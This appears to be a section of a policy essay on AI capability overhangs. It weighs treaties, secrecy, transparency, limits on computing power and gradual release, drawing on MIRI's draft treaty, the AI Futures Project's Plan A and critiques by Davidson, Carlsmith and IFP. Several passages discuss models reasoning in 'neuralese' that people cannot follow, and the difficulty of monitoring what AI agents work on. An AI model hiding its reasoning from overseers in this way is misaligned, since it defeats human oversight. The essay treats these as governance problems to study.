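These cases do not show how often restraint ends in a jump, because people remember the dramatic ones. Many restraints end without a jump. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed the United States 100 long-range interceptors at a single site. The United States left the treaty in 2002, and fifteen years later it had 44 interceptors in total. In biology, a voluntary ban on experiments that combine DNA from different organisms ended in 1975. As AI Impacts notes, strict guidelines replaced the ban, so scientists were never suddenly free to do everything they had postponed.

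Collections of historical data reduce selection bias but do not remove it. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* examined 38 trends and found that 20 contained a jump equal to at least ten years of earlier progress. The researchers had chosen trends that looked as if they might contain jumps, which weakens this as evidence for sudden change. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that only ten events clearly contributed more than a century of progress on the previous trend. Most of these were unrelated to the end of a restraint.

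Stalls are much more common than catch-up growth. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) found 18 plateaus in 11 data series, with an average length of 21 years. The land speed record had three, and only one of them ended in a spurt that looked like catch-up growth. This should lower estimates of the chance that a pause in AI would end in a jump, but not all the way to the rate in these data. Technical limits, changes in fuel prices and lack of interest caused some of the plateaus, and in those cases there may have been no overhang to release.

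The data are also biased in the opposite direction, because Heninger could examine only technologies with a public record of regular measurements. Weapons programmes keep their unused designs secret, and nuclear testing, the case that best fits his definition, came from outside his collections. A fairer sample would start with a list of restraints that ended, including those whose end was uneventful, and record what followed each. It would still contain few cases in which research continued at full speed throughout the restraint, and none in which machines did most of the research.

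## Ways to shrink or contain an overhang

The concern about a laboratory that holds its capabilities steady depends on its research results accumulating, combining quickly, leaking and starting a race. Preventing any one of these would defeat the argument. Five measures might prevent at least one, but each leaves part of the problem in place or makes another part worse.

| Measure | What it should prevent | What it leaves or worsens |
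|---|---|---|
| Do less capabilities research | Results accumulating | Results already found, and spare chips |
| Keep results secret | Results getting out | A bigger loss if they do |
| Publish results | A race set off by a surprise | Anyone with enough chips can use them |
| Build results in gradually | A large stock to combine at once | A stronger system after every step |
| Limit computing power | The training run that would combine them | Methods that keep improving |

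### A treaty to limit research

A laboratory can cut its own capabilities research, but its rivals don't have to follow. The most detailed plan for stopping everyone is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that MIRI's Technical Governance Team published in November 2025. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task) until researchers know how to build it safely, which could take decades.

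The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval and monitoring for runs that use between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban is strict, since training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² calculations and two years to perform 10²⁴.

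These limits would soon stop working if research continued. When algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, it grows 100-fold in

ln 100 / ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years

After that, an unmonitored run could produce a model that takes 10²⁴ calculations to train today. At the sixfold rate, reaching that point would take 2.6 years. This is probably too pessimistic, because many gains appear only in large training runs and would help a small one less. But progress can come in jumps that leave inspectors no time to adjust. The draft cites an estimate that the Transformer alone was equivalent to two years of ordinary progress.

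Article VIII therefore restricts research too. The restrictions cover methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, ways to train it outside monitored facilities, and better AI chips. An international office would decide which of this research to ban and which to allow under monitoring. Countries could not fund, host, teach or publish banned research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal.

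Article IX explains how countries would check compliance. Each would set up an agency to stay in contact with researchers in neighbouring fields, punish violations and receive reports of accidental discoveries. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, monitor where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations such as former AI laboratories. According to the draft, this may be feasible because the top companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably a few hundred are critical. Inspectors would also check the methods used in mid-sized training runs, since a new method would be evidence of banned research.

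Automated research weakens these checks because interviews and employment records show what people are doing, and a few people with thousands of AI agents could do the work of a large laboratory. Inspectors would have to monitor what existing models are working on, which the draft acknowledges is much harder than detecting the training of a new one. The draft therefore proposes stopping before AI can do much AI research. In August 2025 it said that existing models did not obviously have that ability, but this looks dated now that Anthropic says Claude leads a quarter of the company's research and development.

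A ban also can't erase what researchers have already found. If the ban began after a year of automated research, the results would still be in the laboratory's files, and the limits on training would be the main obstacle to using them.

### Keeping results secret

A laboratory can adopt RAND's security levels to keep its results secret without waiting for a treaty. If nothing leaks, its rivals gain nothing from its decision not to use them. But the longer it keeps unused results secret, the more valuable a single theft becomes and the less prepared everyone else is for the consequences.

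Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a US–Chinese agreement, considers an extreme form of secrecy. All frontier research would take place in a secure data centre, and the researchers and auditors inside could neither leave nor send information out. The proposal's guess is that about 14% of algorithmic progress would still leak, compared with about 47% if researchers could come and go and auditors could publish edited reports. The guess for no secrecy at all is only about 67%, because some progress depends on large datasets that are hard to move.

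They call these guesses very rough and say they are not security experts. But if the guesses are even approximately right, moderate secrecy achieves surprisingly little, and secrecy strict enough to work requires researchers to live in confinement.

A laboratory might still make its results less useful to a thief. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique by Tom Davidson, suggests favouring algorithms that work only at large scale and designing software and chips together, so that the software runs very inefficiently on other hardware. A rival with big data centres would still benefit from the large-scale algorithms, but might not benefit from software tied to one kind of chip.

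### Publishing them instead

The AI Futures Project released *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed scenario, in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

The agreement described in *Introducing Plan A* would start by locating existing AI chips and moving them to licensed sites that both countries' auditors could inspect. The paper estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of the chips, because large data centres are hard to hide and manufacturers keep sales records. It calculates that a country that hid the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion with them.

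Sites that train new models would operate under "total research transparency". Their code, experiments, network designs and training methods would become public almost immediately, and outsiders could buy computing time to run their own experiments on the latest models. Model weights, customer data and some training data would stay protected.

In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's creators, contrasts this with projects that hoard secrets for competitive reasons. A secret method is valuable to a company because its competitors don't have it. If all the companies get the method on the same day, a company makes little profit by finding it first and none by storing it.

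The planners give the example of "neuralese", reasoning that a model does in internal signals instead of readable text. Many researchers would like to avoid it because people could no longer follow the model's reasoning. At present, each company has a reason to work on neuralese in case a competitor does. Under full transparency, a company could see whether anyone else was working on neuralese, and it would have to share any advantage it gained from its own work.

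Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, supports transparency for a more practical reason. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she describes preparing a report on the risk that AI companies lose control of their systems. METR had to justify each question in advance by linking it to that risk. It could ask whether a model reasoned in neuralese, but it couldn't ask for a detailed description of how a company trained the model. For months, only a small group inside METR could discuss the answers. When the group finally talked to other experts, those experts raised considerations the group had missed.

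With full transparency, outsiders wouldn't need to know in advance which facts would matter. They could also check directly whether a company was following a rule, and researchers at competing companies would have the expertise and motive to point out violations. But Cotra doubts full transparency will happen, since companies would have to give up extremely valuable secrets and the United States would have to give up much of its lead. She expects a more limited system based on outside auditors, some of them working inside the companies.

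Other critics think Plan A would spread dangerous knowledge. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argues that researchers will probably discover an algorithm efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that controlling large data centres will no longer help if they publish it. The commenter would restrict teaching and publishing about advanced algorithms, as the United States has long done with nuclear weapons and military radar.

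Another participant replies that if American and Chinese officials monitored each other's laboratories but kept the results from the public, both governments would still learn of such an algorithm. Each could then run it in secret, and the agreement would be no more stable than before. The critic accepts that this would be very dangerous but still values the delay. Kokotajlo adds that limits on what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. The risk depends largely on whether such an algorithm exists. The measurements of scale dependence suggest that the biggest past gains needed a lot of computing power, but they can't rule out an exception.

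### When each is safer

Keeping the accumulated results secret denies them to rivals but makes a leak more valuable. Publishing them would remove the surprise, though everyone with the chips to use the results would then have them. In the race model, the better choice seems to depend on how hostile the rivals are to each other.

In the earlier example, the leader is 19 months ahead, or 10 months ahead if its rival has the same algorithms. Suppose that publishing leaves enmity unchanged, while the discovery of a theft raises it to the maximum. Suppose too that after a theft the leader builds in its unused results and so keeps the 10 months. The risks of disaster are then:

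| Enmity at the start | Publish everything | Secrecy without a theft | Secrecy and then a theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 50% |

Publishing under moderate enmity adds no risk and protects the leader from the effects of a theft. When enmity is extreme, secrecy is at least as good as publishing, even if the secrecy eventually fails.

The table leaves out one danger of keeping results secret and one of publishing them. A leader that didn't notice a theft would keep relying on a lead it had lost. Publishing could bring in new competitors, and in the model, risk rises with the number of competitors. Plan A deals with this by having governments take control of the chips, but a laboratory that published its results tomorrow would not have that protection.

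### Stopping a side that leaves the deal

Under Plan A, companies may study new algorithms if they publish them, and governments then decide which are too dangerous to use. The forbidden algorithms form an overhang that every participant shares. Davidson counts both these algorithms and the growing supply of chips as "dry tinder".

He calculates that total computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. By his account, the planners estimate that ten times the computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the agreement collapsed in 2033, the explosion would therefore be 5² = 25 times as fast as without Plan A, and if it collapsed in 2040, 5⁴ = 625 times as fast. A year-long explosion would take two weeks in 2033 and about half a day in 2040.

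The AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* estimates that a tenfold change has about a sixfold effect, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. Over four such changes, the range compounds to roughly 150 to 4,000. The half-day figure is hard to believe, because training takes some minimum time however many chips are used. But losing months of response time would still be dangerous.

Plan A's main defence is a threat called mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and their chips would need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running. China would put its own in Canada, under the same kind of American control. If either country caught the other cheating, it would stop sending the messages and attack the other's data centres. Chip factories and robots would also be in places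 where the rival could destroy them.

Davidson doubts that the victim would detect cheating in time, since a delay of a few days might be too long. He is even less sure that it would carry out the threat. Fear of retaliation deters nuclear attacks, but here it would stop the victim from punishing the cheat, because the victim would expect to lose its own data centres, and much of its economy, in return. China would have another reason to hesitate, since the United States would keep far more chips in protected storage than China would. Mutual destruction would therefore cut China's computing power from about half of America's to a tenth.

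Destroying data centres also leaves knowledge intact. A cheat could copy out its new weights and discoveries before the attack, and everyone would still have the published research. Davidson suggests programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb the data centres without human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then start a war.

### Limiting computing power

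Davidson leans towards the reverse of Plan A, at least at first. Governments would ban new data centres and chip factories, and capability would rise slowly through better software. With fewer chips, researchers could run fewer experiments, and nobody could suddenly train a far larger model. In the discussion of Plan A, one commenter guesses that tight limits on chip supply could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. The AI Futures Project also accepts that limits on chips would be easier to enforce than limits on algorithms.

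The main drawback is that gains from software may be less safe. Developers with plenty of chips can run very large models that reason in readable text, while those with few have more reason to use smaller models that reason in neuralese. Software advances also leak to secret projects more easily than chips do. Davidson replies that a mistaken limit on chips is easier to correct than a mistaken buildup. Governments can allow more chips later, but they will find it very hard to get anyone to destroy valuable data centres.

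However, allowing more chips later would also carry a risk. If algorithms improve for years while chips are scarce, they create an algorithmic overhang, and capabilities would jump when new data centres open. Methods that work best at large scale would make the jump bigger. Capping research while letting chips multiply creates the opposite problem, a compute overhang. To avoid both overhangs, governments would have to restrict both research and chips, as MIRI's draft does. The draft allows limits on yearly chip production so that no country can stockpile enough for a quick breakout.

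The draft lets existing chips keep running because people benefit from the AI models that run on them. It acknowledges that a country might therefore build superintelligence soon after breaking the agreement. If governments instead dismantled the chips and the factories, rebuilding them might take a decade or more.

### Using the results a little at a time

Plan A would also use up the stock of unused results gradually. From the early 2030s, the two countries would raise a shared ceiling on AI capability until AI systems roughly matched the best human experts. Each increase would bring some of these results into use, leaving fewer that could cause a sudden jump. A laboratory can also pace itself, as the two pause models show, but it risks losing its lead.

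The danger is that each increase produces a more capable system, and developers may learn that an increase was too large only after they have built the system. Supporters answer that small steps let researchers test each system before they build the next. They also doubt that a permanent ceiling would last. *Introducing Plan A* compares the agreement to New START, a US–Russian nuclear treaty that broke down in 2023 over the war in Ukraine and expired in 2026. If the agreement is likely to fail within a few decades, an unused stock will be at its largest when it does.

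Someone also has to decide when to raise the ceiling. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique that welcomes open AI science, argues that Plan A describes in detail how governments would watch and threaten each other but has no real procedure for making decisions. This gap is serious because two governments that disagreed about a published method would have no agreed way to decide whether anyone could use it.

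### Acting alone or together

A laboratory can choose secrecy, less research or gradual use on its own. Carlsmith calls this individual restraint and distinguishes two forms. A laboratory that is ahead can "burn" its lead by spending the time on safety and resuming before anyone overtakes it. Or it can drop out of the race and accept that it will fall behind. Burning a lead gives the laboratory only as much time as it is ahead, and dropping out doesn't stop the others. Carlsmith therefore thinks restraint will often have to be collective, through regulation inside each country and agreements between countries.

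He is more hopeful about cooperation than people who see AI development as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival will rush, you have reason to rush too. But if the rival waits, rushing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%, and few advantages would be worth that. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Both sides can settle on waiting, even if neither can force the other to, as long as each expects the other to wait.

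Carlsmith accepts that the real situation may be worse than a stag hunt. A government that doesn't believe in the danger will rush ahead no matter what its rival does, and it won't see a reason to sign an agreement.

Carlsmith supports what he calls building the brakes, which means preparing now so that governments and companies can slow down later if the evidence calls for it. He doesn't think every form of restraint would help. He worries most about agreements that concentrate power or give ground to authoritarian governments. He lists overhangs as another possible harm, because a sudden release of accumulated progress could hurt a society that hasn't had time to adapt.

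### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies similarly asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wrote that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that the ability to limit its speed is a good response.

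In its August assessment, IFP noted that the letter offers little specific evidence. Its claims about risk and pacing rely more on qualitative arguments than its claim about automation does, though IFP could not rule them out. IFP also called "pacing" vague because the word could cover many policies with very different downsides. IFP's own version applies only once research crosses a risk threshold, and progress under it could still be much faster than today.

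Moving chips and staff out of dangerous research at that point would slow the growth of an algorithmic overhang, but the chips would still exist. A company that moved them to serving customers could move them back to research.

Most of IFP's 23 recommendations are preparations that would be useful even if the danger turned out to be small. They include a data centre that inspectors could fully verify and a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body. IFP also wants Washington to use its existing dialogue with China to work out guidelines for rapid capability growth. Unlike Plan A, IFP's recommendations would tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to extend the American lead.

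As a compromise between secrecy and openness, IFP also asks companies to publish how fast they make discoveries, how they divide their computing power, and how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones. It would exempt breakthroughs that foreign companies lack. Outsiders could then estimate the size of an overhang without learning the methods behind it. But a rival would also learn how much there was to steal, which might encourage a theft.

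IFP would leave this disclosure voluntary. Its legislative proposals concern how companies manage risk. It also describes several federal bills pending in August. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would make developers send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, from June, would cover internal models that show, without prompting, that they can materially speed up AI research. Another bill would protect employees who report dangers. None of the provisions IFP describes would require a company to report how many unused results it holds.
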